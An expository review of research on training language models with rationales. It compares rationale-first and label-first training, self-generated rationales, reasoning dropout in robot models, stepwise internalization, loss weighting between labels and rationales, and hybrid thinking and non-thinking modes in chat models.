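Su and colleagues attribute the result to how the rationales were written. GPT-5.4 wrote each one to justify a known outcome, so it chose risk factors that fit that outcome, whether or not they are less common among people with the opposite outcome. A model that learns to reproduce these rationales learns to write like a clinician without learning to tell the two outcomes apart. In use, it bases its prediction on a rationale it wrote without being given the outcome.

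Two of the errors show how this can happen. One control had high blood fats, a high body mass index, a smoking habit and low cognitive scores. The rationale-first model treated these as sufficient evidence of coming dementia, while the model trained only on labels classified the case correctly. Another person, who later developed dementia, had high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and anaemia. The rationale-first model dismissed all of these because the record contained no explicit dementia code. That remark fits an explanation of why someone will stay healthy, but it isn't evidence about risk, because the task is to predict the first dementia code and so no record contains one.

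The label-first result rules out the explanations that writing long medical texts damaged the models or that the rationale outweighed the label's single token in the loss. Label-first order trains on the same text, so either problem should have hurt it too. The result does not rule out gradient starvation, because only label-first order makes the model learn to predict the label from the record alone. To test for gradient starvation, one could make a rationale-first model answer with an empty rationale. If it still ranked people badly, it had never properly learned to predict the label from the record.

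How the models produced their scores may also matter. A rationale-first model writes one rationale and scores the label given that text, rather than averaging over all the rationales it might write. If the rationale already contains a conclusion, the score will be close to 0 or 1 and will lose most of the information about degrees of risk.

This can lower ROC-AUC even when the model estimates each person's risk correctly. In an invented example, half of all people have a 40% risk of dementia and the other half have a 10% risk. Scoring people by these risks gives an ROC-AUC of 0.70. Suppose the model instead writes a rationale for dementia with 40% probability for each person in the first half and 10% for each person in the second. If people score 1 when their rationale is for dementia and 0 otherwise, ROC-AUC falls to 0.56.

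The error counts allow a rough estimate of how much this contributed. At their best settings, label-only training produced 26 false alarms and missed 98 future patients, while training with free rationales produced 86 false alarms and missed 112. ROC-AUC calculated from these yes-or-no verdicts alone would be 0.72 and 0.64, a gap of 0.08, compared with a gap of 0.15 using the graded scores. So about half of the loss is in the verdicts themselves, and the rest is in the finer ranking. The rationale-first model made 198 errors in total, more than the 189 that would result from predicting that nobody would develop dementia.

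The difference between ranking and verdicts was clearer in a smaller check on heart disease and stroke, which used one model and one training run per format. The rationale-first model ranked people slightly worse than the label-only model, with an ROC-AUC of 0.632 against 0.669, but it identified 12.3% of the future patients, compared with 2.9%.

If one-sided rationales are part of the problem, the order of label and rationale should matter less when the rationale cannot be one-sided. Du, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Make Your Decision Convincing! A Unified Two-Stage Framework*, compared the two orders on tasks where the rationale is a set of sentences copied from a passage. Putting the label first was more accurate on four datasets, by 0.5 to 3.9 points, and on a fifth the rationale-first version did not train stably. The differences are modest, as expected, but the tasks and the measure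 also differ from those in the dementia study.

### Training on rationales like those in use

One remedy is to let the model write its own training rationales. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, did this in a loop:

1. Show the model ten questions with rationales, then have it write a rationale and an answer for every training question.
2. Keep the rationales that ended in the correct answer.
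3. For each question it got wrong, add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model try again. Keep the new rationale if it ends in the correct answer.
4. Delete the hint from the example, as if the model had reasoned from the question alone.
5. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and start again with the result.

Without step 3, the loop would stall because questions the model never solves would never enter the training set. In one example, the hint marks "grocery cart" as the answer to where you put grapes just before checking out, so the model only has to find a reason for it.

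With the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, accuracy on CommonsenseQA was 60.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone, 68.8% with the loop but no hints, and 72.5% with hints. Sun and colleagues found the opposite on the same dataset, and a likely reason is the source of the rationales. In the final round, the model wrote rationales unaided for 78.2% of the training questions and with a hint for another 8.5%. So about nine in ten training rationales came from the same process the model would use later.

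The size of the gain also depends on whether the ten worked examples stay in the prompt during fine-tuning, as they did in the runs that reached 68.8% and 72.5%. Without them, the loop reached 60.9% with no hints, hardly better than training on answers alone, and 69.9% with hints. Hints therefore produced much of the gain in that setting, even though they reintroduce rationales written with the answer already given.

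The filter in step 2 checks only the answer, and a bad rationale can end in a right answer by luck. With five options, a useless rationale followed by a guess passes a fifth of the time, and with two options, half the time. Zelikman and colleagues warn that yes-or-no decisions will yield many poor rationales for this reason. Dementia prediction would be worse, because about 79% of the people in that dataset are controls. A model that always argued against dementia would have about 79% of its rationales pass.

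Another approach is to assume that rationales will be flawed and train the model to read flawed text. Hartill, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2023), in *Answering Unseen Questions With Smaller Language Models*, trained small answering models on a broad set of tasks plus either gold rationales, or long Wikipedia passages with many irrelevant sentences, or both. At test time, the models received rationales from a larger model, either StableVicuna or BLOOM. BLOOM's rationales contained more falsehoods. The table gives the mean score over five datasets.

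| Text supplied at test time | Trained with gold rationales | Trained with noisy passages | Trained with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableVicuna rationale | 44.5 | 44.2 | 45.3 |
| BLOOM rationale | 39.5 | 42.0 | 40.3 |
| StableVicuna rationale and retrieved passages | 42.7 | 46.3 | 47.2 |

Training with gold rationales alone was adequate when the test rationales came from StableVicuna. When they came from BLOOM, it scored 2.5 points lower than training with noisy passages, as one would expect if gold rationales make a model too trusting. Adding noisy passages to the gold rationales improved results by 4.5 points when the test text was long and mixed, but by only 0.8 points when it contained rationales alone. Adding noisy passages therefore mainly helps with irrelevant text, and the evidence that it protects against a short, confident and wrong rationale is weak.

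Hartill and colleagues also tried a separate model that rates each text for relevance and truth, and used the ratings to choose which text the answering model saw. This raised the bottom-left score from 42.7 to 45.5 but gave no improvement once training included noisy passages.

Mixing training examples with and without rationales can itself serve as a remedy. Du and colleagues trained one T5 model both to pick out the sentences that matter in a passage and to decide from them. For the decision, the model saw the gold sentences in some examples, the whole passage in others, and both in the rest. When tested, it decided from the sentences it had picked. Compared with training decisions on gold sentences alone, the mixture raised accuracy on all five datasets, by 0.6 to 5.5 points, with the largest gain on a test set of only 200 film reviews. When the model could also see the whole passage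 while deciding, accuracy rose further on four of the five datasets, presumably because it could recover from a bad choice of sentences.

### What label-first order gives up

Label-first order avoids the problem because the model answers before writing the rationale. A mismatch still affects the explanation, since the model is trained to explain correct labels but in use has to explain its own, which may be wrong.

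*Reason2Decide* (Hasan, Bashier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by training a T5 model in two stages. In the first, the model learns only to write rationales from the input. In the second, it learns to predict the label and, as a separate task, to write a rationale given the input and a label. That label is the correct one for the first 5% of the training steps. The model's own prediction then replaces it increasingly often, up to 90% of the time, a cap meant to limit the effect of wrong predictions.

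The target is always the gold rationale, even when the label in the prompt is wrong, so on those examples the model is trained to write an explanation that contradicts its own prediction. The scheme still seems to help. The largest dataset consists of notes from a Canadian telephone health line, and the model has to choose among 12 recommendations, from care at home to going straight to an emergency department. A language model judge rated the explanations T5-base wrote under this scheme 4.37 out of 5 for how well they justified the prediction, compared with 4.09 and 4.05 for two versions of an earlier method.

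The predictions also improved. Macro F1, which combines false alarms and misses and counts rare and common recommendations equally, was 57.10 with label-only training and 59.92 with the full method. It was 57.28 without the gradual change from correct to predicted labels, and 58.25 without the first stage. On a second dataset, of biomedical yes-or-no questions, the gradual change made no difference to the predictions, but that test had only 82 questions.

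Like any label-first model, this one gives its answer before its explanation, so the explanations could have improved its predictions only by changing the weights during training. The model cannot revise a wrong answer while writing the explanation.

Rationale-first order allows that kind of correction but does not guarantee that the model uses the reason. On FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against a passage, Du and colleagues found that a rationale-first model still judged the claim correctly in 85.1% of the cases where it had picked the wrong sentences as its rationale. In those cases, it must have relied largely on the rest of the passage.

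How much accuracy is lost by putting the label first depends on whether the model needs the rationale to reach an answer it cannot work out in one step. The rationale was apparently not needed for this in the dementia study, but it is for addition. Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-J add numbers of up to five digits by writing out each column from the right, with the carry. It reached 89.5% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without these steps. The first digit of a sum can depend on a carry from the last column, and a label-first model would have to write that digit before working out any carries.

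## Rationales as an optional output: dropping the reasoning and balancing the loss

A model that always writes its reason first may never learn to decide from the input alone. One remedy is to leave the rationale out of some of its training examples. With a rationale share of ρ, the average loss on such a mixture is:

loss = −ρ [log p(r | x) + log p(y | x, r)] − (1 − ρ) log p(y | x)

The only new term, compared with the mixture in which people supply the rationales, is log p(r | x), which trains the model to write the reasoning. This term may also change direct mode, because it trains the same weights to predict from the input what a good reason would mention. The clearest experiments on this come from robotics, where the "answer" is a movement.

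### Five ways to train a robot on reasoning

*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) studies vision-language-action models. These models take a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the black bowl on the plate", and output a robot arm movement as a short series of tokens. With full reasoning, the model first writes a plan, the current subtask, the next simple movement, its reasons for both, and the positions of the gripper and the objects. This is known to help in unfamiliar scenes, but generating the text delays the arm's movement.

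Chen and colleagues considered three explanations for the benefit. Learning to write the text could make the network represent the useful features of a scene. Having the text in view during training could make the right movements easier to learn. Or the extra tokens could simply give the network more computation. They designed five recipes to separate these effects:

- In pre-training, the model first spends 100,000 steps learning to write the reasoning, then 200,000 steps learning only movements.
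- In co-training, it learns both at once but in separate examples, so a movement never follows a piece of reasoning.
- In reasoning dropout, the reasoning stands before the movement, but the training program deletes a random number of its parts, from none to all. The loss covers the movement and whatever reasoning is left.
- Scaffolding is the same as dropout, except that the loss covers only the movement. This is the mixture with an optional input.
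- With thinking tokens, 50 to 350 meaningless dots take the place of the reasoning, again with no loss on them.

If the parts that dropout can remove are the seven kinds of text in the annotations, it removes all the reasoning from only one example in eight.

The main test was LIBERO-90, a set of 90 simulated household tasks. One harder version moves objects into positions outside the range seen in training, and another also adds irrelevant objects. The table gives success rates in per cent, and each figure for the standard version is based on 4,500 attempts. Only the model with full reasoning generated reasoning during these tests.

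| Training | Learns to write reasoning | Movement follows reasoning in training | Standard version | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movements only | no | no | 82.0 | 67.4 |
| 100 thinking tokens | no | only dots | 79.5 | 63.9 |
| Co-training | yes | no | 84.2 | 69.3 |
| Scaffolding | no | yes, in part | 84.1 | 70.3 |
| Pre-training | yes, beforehand | no | 87.1 | 72.8 |
| Reasoning dropout | yes | yes, in part | 89.4 | 76.4 |
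| Full reasoning | yes | yes | 90.8 | 76.6 |

Compared with training on movements only, the average rose by 5.4 points with pre-training, 2.9 with scaffolding and 1.9 with co-training. With thinking tokens, it fell by 3.8 points, a figure averaged over tests with 100, 200 and 300 dots. Dropout raised the average by 9.0 points, practically as much as full reasoning, although the model acted without writing anything. The standard errors, about 0.4 points, cover only the variation between attempts, not between training runs.

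The most useful comparison is between scaffolding and dropout, which differ only in whether the loss covers the reasoning. Dropout, which includes the reasoning in the loss, scores 6.1 points higher in direct mode. Co-training, where the model learns to write the reasoning without using it, and scaffolding, where it uses the reasoning without learning to write it, gained a combined 4.8 points, far less than dropout, which does both. The lack of a loss on the rationale may be part of why the mixtures with human-supplied rationales never improved direct mode on CommonsenseQA or QuaRTz.

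It is less clear why pre-training beat co-training. The co-trained model saw twice as many reasoning examples, so a shortage of them is not the reason. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model learned to pick movements from poor features before the reasoning task had produced better ones, and that nothing in training then pushed it to switch. They did not examine the networks to check this.

The results with thinking tokens count against the third explanation but don't rule it out. A written word can store an intermediate result for later tokens to use, whereas every dot enters the network in the same form regardless of what came before it. The model was also small for its kind, with about 1 billion parameters.

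### The ranking changes on a real arm

Chen and colleagues then tested four 7-billion-parameter models on a real robot arm, 111 times each. The tasks resembled those in Bridge, a large and varied collection of robot demonstrations. Full reasoning succeeded in 77.5% of attempts, pre-training in 69.4%, dropout in 60.4% and training on movements only in 50.5%. With standard errors of 4 to 5 points, full reasoning and pre-training clearly beat training on movements only. Dropout's lead over training on movements only and pre-training's lead over dropout could both be due to chance.

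Chen and colleagues' dropout model was an earlier model whose training data happened to lack reasoning for a significant portion of the examples, not one trained with the recipe described above. They ran it with the reasoning switched off. The full-reasoning result apparently comes from the same model with the reasoning switched on. If so, the 17-point difference measures what writing the reasoning adds when the model acts, but it is little evidence of how well deliberate dropout would work on such data.

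On LIBERO-90, writing the reasoning did not improve the dropout model's success. Chen and colleagues think this is because the reasoning varies little within each of the 90 tasks, which makes it easy to absorb into the weights. The real-world tasks were more varied. When the target was high up, success was 58.3% with reasoning and 25.0% without, and the arm sometimes hit the platform. When moving an object to the left or right of another, the model did no worse without reasoning, perhaps because the training instructions mention left and right so often. The model attempted each of these tasks only a few times.

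The model is much faster without reasoning. It makes 3 to 4 decisions per second on a consumer graphics card without optimised software, compared with 1 to 1.2 with full reasoning on a data-centre chip with that software. Chen and colleagues call this a threefold speed-up, but full reasoning gives only 0.3 to 0.5 decisions per second on the same consumer card, so the speed-up there is closer to ninefold. They recommend full reasoning where success matters most, dropout for narrow sets of tasks or where users want to switch the reasoning on and off, and pre-training for varied tasks. Pre-training also allows the reasoning and the movements to come from different data.

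Later robot models have adopted the optional form. Mazzaglia, Sancaktar and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Training for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained one model to act directly, write out its reasoning before acting or follow instructions. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) includes the reasoning in each training example with a set probability. After training, the robot can write only part of the reasoning, update it only occasionally or omit it. In *TacitVLA* (2026), the component that produces a movement never receives the reasoning written for that moment, so the arm does not have to wait for it. On tasks that need memory, the model writes its notes while the arm is moving.

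### Dropping parts of a search record

Deleting random parts of the reasoning predates its use in robots. In *Dualformer*, Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained small networks from scratch to find shortest paths through mazes. The reasoning was a record of the steps taken by A*, a standard search algorithm. It has a "create" entry for each square the algorithm adds to its list of squares to explore and a "close" entry for each square it has finished with. Each entry also gives the estimated costs of reaching the start and the goal.

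For each maze in a training batch, the program chose at random how much of this record to keep. It kept the whole record 45% of the time, and 5% of the time it removed the whole record and left only the path. Otherwise, it made one of three partial cuts, each with a probability of one sixth. The first removed the "close" entries, the second removed those entries and the costs, and the third removed both of these and a random 30% of the "create" entries.

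The user selects the mode by adding one word after the maze. After "plan", the model outputs the path directly, and after "create", it writes a search record first. With neither word, the model's output probabilities determine whether it starts with the path or the search record. General chat models have similar switches.

In direct mode, the mixed model found a shortest path for 80.0% of mazes of 30 by 30 squares, compared with 30.0% for a network of the same size trained only on paths. In explained mode, it reached 97.6%, compared with 93.3% for a network trained on complete records, and its records were 44% shorter. These percentages come from a lenient test, which counted a maze as solved if any of 64 sampled answers was a shortest path. The mixed model in direct mode also scored higher than the path-only network, 0.906 to 0.500, on a measure that averages over all 64 answers and penalises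 detours.

Direct mode improved greatly here, even though only one in twenty training examples used it. The partial records seem to be part of the reason. Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues also trained networks on mixtures of only complete records and bare paths, with bare paths making up between 5% and 80% of the examples. The model trained with partial records beat all of them in both modes, on four sizes of maze and on the puzzle game Sokoban. Similarly, in the phrasebook experiment by Zhu and colleagues, leaving out a random part of the helpful text was essential.

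When the user did not choose a mode, the share of successful answers with a written search rose with maze size and wall density. Direct answers fail more often on hard mazes, so this share would rise even if the model chose its mode at random, and the rise alone does not show that the model chose sensibly when to reason. The model was trained on mazes where 30% to 50% of squares were walls, and it solved none of 50 mazes with 10% or 20% walls, even in explained mode.

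Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tried the method on competition mathematics, where they deleted each step of a written solution with a fixed probability. Deleting 10% of steps raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B from 16.9% to 18.6% in explained mode and from 9.6% to 11.3% in direct mode. For Llama-3-8B, the gains were under one point at every deletion rate.

The solutions averaged six to ten steps. At a deletion rate of 10%, a six-step solution has a one-in-a-million chance of losing every step, so Mistral improved in direct mode with practically no rationale-free examples. However, this improvement was relative to a model trained on complete solutions, not one trained only on labels. The result therefore shows that partial deletion is better for direct mode than no deletion, but leaves open whether the reasoning helped direct mode at all.

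### Removing the reasoning a few tokens at a time

Random deletion keeps both modes, but Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, gave up the explained mode to make the direct mode as good as possible. Their method, stepwise internalization, starts with a model that writes out its reasoning and shortens that reasoning during training until none is left.

Their example is 12 × 34, with all numbers written backwards because that makes the digits easier to predict. The input is 2 1 × 4 3. The reasoning is 8 4 + 0 6 3, which stands for 48 + 360, and the answer is 8 0 4. At first the model learns to write all of this. Then the training program removes the 8, so the model has to begin its reasoning with the 4. Next it removes the 4, then the plus sign, and so on, until the model has to write 8 0 4 straight after the input. If s of the m reasoning tokens z are gone,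 the loss is:

loss = −log p(z_{s+1}, …, z_m, y | x)

At each stage, the model has to do only slightly more of the work internally than before, and the remaining tokens still guide it.

GPT-2 Small, a model with only 117 million parameters, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers this way with 99% accuracy. Label-only training reached 0% on that task and 29% on four-digit numbers. Writing the steps out gave 100% but took 11 times as long. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the results were more mixed:

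| Model | Label-only | Reasoning removed stepwise | Reasoning written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13 | 30 | 41 |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28 | 31 | 74 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 51 | 68 |

Phi-3 gained the most from writing out its reasoning but kept almost none of that gain in direct mode. So the gain does not always carry over from explained mode to direct mode, and its size does not predict how much of it will.

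The training is also fragile. Each removal gives the model a task it has not practised, so its loss jumps. Deng and colleagues reduced the jumps by removing extra tokens from about 2% of the examples, so that the model saw the next stage early. They also reset the optimiser, the part of the training program that adjusts the weights using statistics from earlier steps, because those statistics did not fit the new task. Without either measure, accuracy on seven-digit numbers collapsed and did not recover. Removing 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8 had the same effect. Even with the usual settings, one of two runs on nine-digit numbers failed, though they differed only in their random seed.

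Deleting tokens from the end of the reasoning worked much worse than deleting them from the beginning. Deng and colleagues suspect that the network can work out early steps while it reads the input, but has only a few positions left to work out late ones. Longer reasoning also takes more training to remove. A nine-digit multiplication has 246 reasoning tokens, so removing 8 per pass takes 31 passes through 808,000 examples.

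If users can accept some reasoning in the output, training can stop before removing all of it. On 11-digit numbers, where removing all the reasoning failed, a partly trained model got over 70% right and ran four times as fast as one using complete reasoning. Deng and colleagues suggested a model with both modes as future work.

Two later studies examine what the network learns. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) analyses a simpler task, parity, in which the model multiplies a set of values, each 1 or −1. The written reasoning multiplies the values in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. When training replaces the removed steps with zeros, the network can compute each round of products in one of its layers. This suggests how a 12-layer model could do a multiplication with far more than 12 steps. Many of the steps do not depend on each other, so one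 layer can do them at the same time.

In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), the more reasoning tokens a network absorbed, the worse it did on inputs from a different source than its training data. Its task was to follow a simple machine that changes state with every input symbol and to report the final state. We would expect this decline if the network had replaced some of the steps with shortcuts that work only on familiar inputs.

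### A long rationale outweighs a short label

All these methods change which tokens the model has to write, but the weight of each token in the loss also matters. The usual loss weights every token in a batch equally, so a long text counts for more than a short one. If a rationale-first example has a 100-token rationale and a one-token label, the label's share of the loss weight is 1/101, or about 1%.

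Adding examples without rationales helps less than one might expect. The next table shows the same calculation for mixtures, again with 100-token rationales and one-token labels.

| Rationale share | Weight on rationales | Weight on labels after a rationale | Weight on labels in direct mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.3% | 0.8% | 15.8% |
| 20% | 95.2% | 1.0% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 98.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
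| 100% | 99.0% | 1.0% | 0% |

With an even mixture, direct mode gets about 1% of the weight. If the training program instead averages the loss within each example first and then across examples, direct mode gets 50%. Two developers with the same data can therefore train quite different models because their software averages the loss differently.

These weights don't measure how much the model learns from each part, since much of a rationale is predictable language that adds little to the loss. But the label after a rationale is often predictable too, for the reason given under gradient starvation, so the label in a rationale-first example has both a low weight and a weak error signal.

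The imbalance may also have affected the robot results. In the LIBERO tests, a movement is seven tokens long and the reasoning is roughly 50 to 350, so the usual average over all tokens gave movements between 2% and 12% of the weight in co-training. The second stage of pre-training trained the model to predict only movements, which could be part of why pre-training did better than co-training. However, dropout did better still with a similar imbalance.

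One answer is to give the label and the rationale separate losses. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, introduced this two-task form. They had PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, write rationales for four datasets, then trained T5 models on two kinds of example. If the input began with the prefix "label", the target was the label alone. If it began with "rationale", the target was the rationale alone. The total loss was:

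loss = label loss + λ × rationale loss

The weight λ sets how much the rationales count in the loss. At test time, the model only had to output the label, so the rationales did not slow it down.

The next table compares this with label-only training and the usual rationale-first order, for a T5 model with 220 million parameters. ANLI tests the same task as SNLI with harder examples, and SVAMP consists of arithmetic word problems.

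| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
| Rationale-first | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
| Two tasks | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |

The two-task form was the best on every dataset, but its gain was large only on ANLI, at six points. Rationales from GPT-NeoX, a much smaller model with 20 billion parameters, helped less, and on SVAMP they added only 0.4 points. The benefit was clearer in the amount of data needed. On e-SNLI, the two-task form trained on an eighth of the examples beat label-only training on all of them.

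### Mix and Align

Unlike the rationale-first order, the two-task form both separates the tasks and balances their losses, so its success does not show which change matters. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, came closer to an answer by comparing two versions that both separate the tasks. They collected 34 Chinese datasets for tasks such as classifying topics and detecting whether a writer supports a proposal. A commercial model, Hunyuan-turbo, wrote a rationale for each of 252,507 training examples after seeing the correct label.

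Their first version, Mix, fills each batch with random examples of two kinds. One asks for the label and the other for the reasoning, which ends by stating the answer. The loss is an average over all tokens:

loss(Mix) = (sum of losses on all tokens in the batch) / (number of all tokens in the batch)

The second version, Align, puts the two examples made from the same input into the same batch and averages each kind separately:

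loss(Align) = (sum over label tokens) / (number of label tokens) + (sum over rationale tokens) / (number of rationale tokens)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a one-token label has a loss of 2 and each of 100 rationale tokens has a loss of 1. Under Mix, the loss is 102/101, or about 1.01, and the label contributes about 2% of it. Under Align, the loss is 2 + 1, and the label contributes two thirds. If the reported lengths count tokens, the rationales in this collection average 222 to 497 tokens, depending on the task, so the real imbalance under Mix was greater than in this example.

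Shi and colleagues trained Qwen1.5 models of four sizes and tested them on five of the tasks. The table gives scores in per cent, averaged over these tasks and three training runs. They call the label-first order Explain and the rationale-first order Reason.

| Mode in use | Training | 0.5B | 1.8B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Label-only | 73.4 | 80.6 | 88.5 | 91.4 |
| Direct | Label-first | 68.1 | 75.4 | 84.4 | 89.9 |
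| Direct | Mix | 70.5 | 78.0 | 87.0 | 91.0 |
| Direct | Align | 77.0 | 83.5 | 88.8 | 91.8 |
| Explained | Rationale-first | 61.3 | 68.0 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Explained | Mix | 64.1 | 70.3 | 82.0 | 89.9 |
| Explained | Align | 65.5 | 72.4 | 81.8 | 88.1 |

For the smallest model, the same rationales lowered the direct-mode score by 2.9 points under Mix and raised it by 3.6 under Align. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the separate averages. This is plausible, but Align also pairs the two examples from each input, and they did not test the pairing by itself.

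The gain over label-only training shrinks to 0.3 points at 7B and 0.4 at 32B. Align beat label-only training on every task in the main results, and Shi and colleagues describe it as consistently better. But when they repeated the 7B training to compare weights, Align scored 94.05% on detecting a writer's stance, below the 94.41% of label-only training. For larger models, it is safe to conclude only that balanced rationales don't harm direct mode. For small models the benefit looks real, and it was largest on reading questions that need common sense, where the 1.8B model rose from 68.8% to 77.4%.

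Label-first training did worse than label-only training at every size, whereas in the dementia study it did at least as well. Token imbalance could explain the worse results here, but the dementia rationales were also long. The studies differ in tasks, models and measures, and neither shows which difference matters.

To find the best balance, Shi and colleagues multiplied the label loss by a weight between 0 and 1 and the rationale loss by the remainder. They report these direct-mode averages:

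| Weight on the label loss | 0.5B | 1.8B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.6 | 50.2 | 64.1 |
| 0.25 | 75.6 | 81.7 | 88.1 |
| 0.5 | 77.2 | 83.7 | 88.7 |
| 0.75 | 76.7 | 83.1 | 88.6 |
| 1 (label-only) | 73.4 | 80.6 | 88.5 |

Equal weights were best on average at all three sizes, but 0.75 was nearly as good, so the exact value hardly matters as long as the label keeps a substantial weight. At a label weight of 0, where the model trains only on reasoning that ends in an answer, direct-mode accuracy collapsed. The 0.5B model scored 25.6%, barely above its 24.0% before training. T5 also lost direct-mode accuracy when every example included a human-written rationale. Format may explain some of the collapse, since a model trained only to reason first may not give a bare answer when asked for one.

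*Balanced Thinking* (2026), which trains models that read both images and text, gradually changes the weights on the reasoning and the answer during training. It also counts the marker that ends the reasoning as part of the answer. This gives the marker a higher weight, which encourages the model to stop reasoning and answer. Otherwise, the model might keep reasoning without reaching a conclusion.

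Balancing the loss did not make explained mode better than direct mode. With Align, explained answers were 11.5 points less accurate than direct ones at 0.5B and 3.7 points less accurate at 32B. Shi and colleagues had annotators examine cases where the 7B model's direct answer was right but its reasoning led to a wrong one, with 200 cases from each of two tasks. Most of the errors came from misreading the input rather than from faulty logic. For example, one person wrote that they supported a ban on electric bikes after one hit them on the pavement. The model misread "support" as support for the bikes and concluded that the writer opposed the ban. Shi and colleagues argue that these tasks usually depend on one key part of the text, so a rationale that discusses every part creates more chances to misread something.

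The rationales also helped on tasks the models had not trained on. Shi and colleagues trained models on all the tasks except one, then tested direct mode on the one left out. On reading comprehension, the 0.5B model scored 15.0% before training, 28.2% after training with labels only, and 39.4% with Align. The 7B model scored 80.8% with labels only and 81.4% with Align, both slightly above the 80.0% of an untrained 72B model from the same series. On the reading questions that need common sense, the 7B model scored 73.1% with Align, far below the 72B model's 84.6%. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences at 7B may be due to chance, but the 11-point gain at 0.5B is probably too large to be explained that way.

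## Switching between modes and why reasoning leaks into direct answers

A one-word label or a seven-token robot movement leaves no room for reasoning. Chat models answer in free text, so a model can skip its reasoning block as instructed and still reason in the visible answer. This behavior, called mode leakage, makes accuracy in direct mode hard to interpret.

### How a chat model receives its mode

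Developers of chat models usually call explained mode "thinking" and direct mode "non-thinking". In explained mode, the model writes its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, then gives its answer. A control signal in the prompt sets the mode, as the word after the maze did in Dualformer. The model learns to follow this signal from a mixture of explained and direct examples.

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes two such signals for Qwen3, a family of downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba. One is a written flag in the user's message or the developer's standing instructions. The other is an empty reasoning block, with the closing marker directly after the opening one. The direct training examples contain both. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that when a developer switches thinking off, the software puts the empty block at the start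 of the answer and the model continues from there.

A model can ignore a mode flag, but if the software has already closed the reasoning block, the model cannot write in it. The model can still reason after the closing marker, because the marker only changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow. The same weights were also trained on thousands of examples in which a worked argument tends to come before a correct answer.

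A model has to learn in training what the signal means. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a non-thinking release with no mode switch. On AIME24, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics contest, the model wrote over 9,000 tokens per answer, and adding the no-thinking flag reduced this only to 7,950. Later training can also erase a mode. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3 models to assign codes to German tumour diagnoses. Afterwards, the models no longer reasoned even with thinking switched on, presumably because the new examples contained only answers.

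### Qwen3: reasoning first, fusion second

The largest Qwen3 models acquired their two modes in four stages:

1. The model learned to write long reasoning from solved problems in mathematics, code and science. The developers removed questions that an older model could answer without reasoning.
2. It practised on 3,995 harder problems by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever the model did in attempts that pass an automatic check.
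3. In the fusion stage, it trained on a mixture of explained and direct examples.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task, including obeying the flags.

To make the explained examples for stage 3, the developers had the stage 2 model write reasoning for the stage 1 questions and kept the acceptable attempts. As in STaR, the training rationales were therefore produced in nearly the same way as those the model writes when in use. The direct examples covered a wider range of tasks, including translation and role-playing. Some explained examples had no flag, so the model learned to think by default.

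The next table gives scores for Qwen3-32B after the last three stages. LiveCodeBench tests programming, MMLU-Redux tests general knowledge, and CounterFactQA tests whether the model identifies questions based on false premises.

| Test | Explained, stage 2 | Explained, stage 3 | Explained, stage 4 | Direct, stage 3 | Direct, stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
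| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| MMLU-Redux | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 86.7 | 85.7 |
| CounterFactQA | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | 64.3 | 66.4 |

Scores in explained mode fell by two to three points on hard mathematics and programming over the last two training stages. The Qwen team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks caused the drop, and accepted it for the sake of versatility. They did not compare these stages with further training on explained examples alone, so the effect of adding direct mode on these scores is unknown.

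The test measured whether the model changed mode when flags were inserted at random into conversations. The model followed the flags in 88.7% of cases after fusion and 98.9% after stage 4. A model could score well on this test and still reason in its visible answers.

Fusion also enabled the model to answer from unfinished reasoning, although the developers had not trained this ability directly. The model does this when the software stops its reasoning at a limit set by the user and inserts a sentence saying that time is short. The smaller Qwen3 models skipped the four stages and learned both modes by imitating the larger models. This imitation took about a tenth of the computing time.

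### A direct mode that still reasons

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well mixed training separates the modes. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an older model, on mathematics problems. The explained examples contained long reasoning by DeepSeek-R1, and the direct examples were ordinary worked solutions, so direct mode here means a short solution, not a bare answer. To detect leakage, they counted reflection words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which suggest that the model is reconsidering its work.

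These are their results on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Training | Mode in use | Accuracy (%) | Mean length in tokens | Reflection words, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct examples only | Direct | 53.1 | 430 | 0 |
| Mixture | Direct | 77.4 | 2,971 | 64,622 |
| Mixture | Explained | 86.1 | 4,539 | 105,655 |

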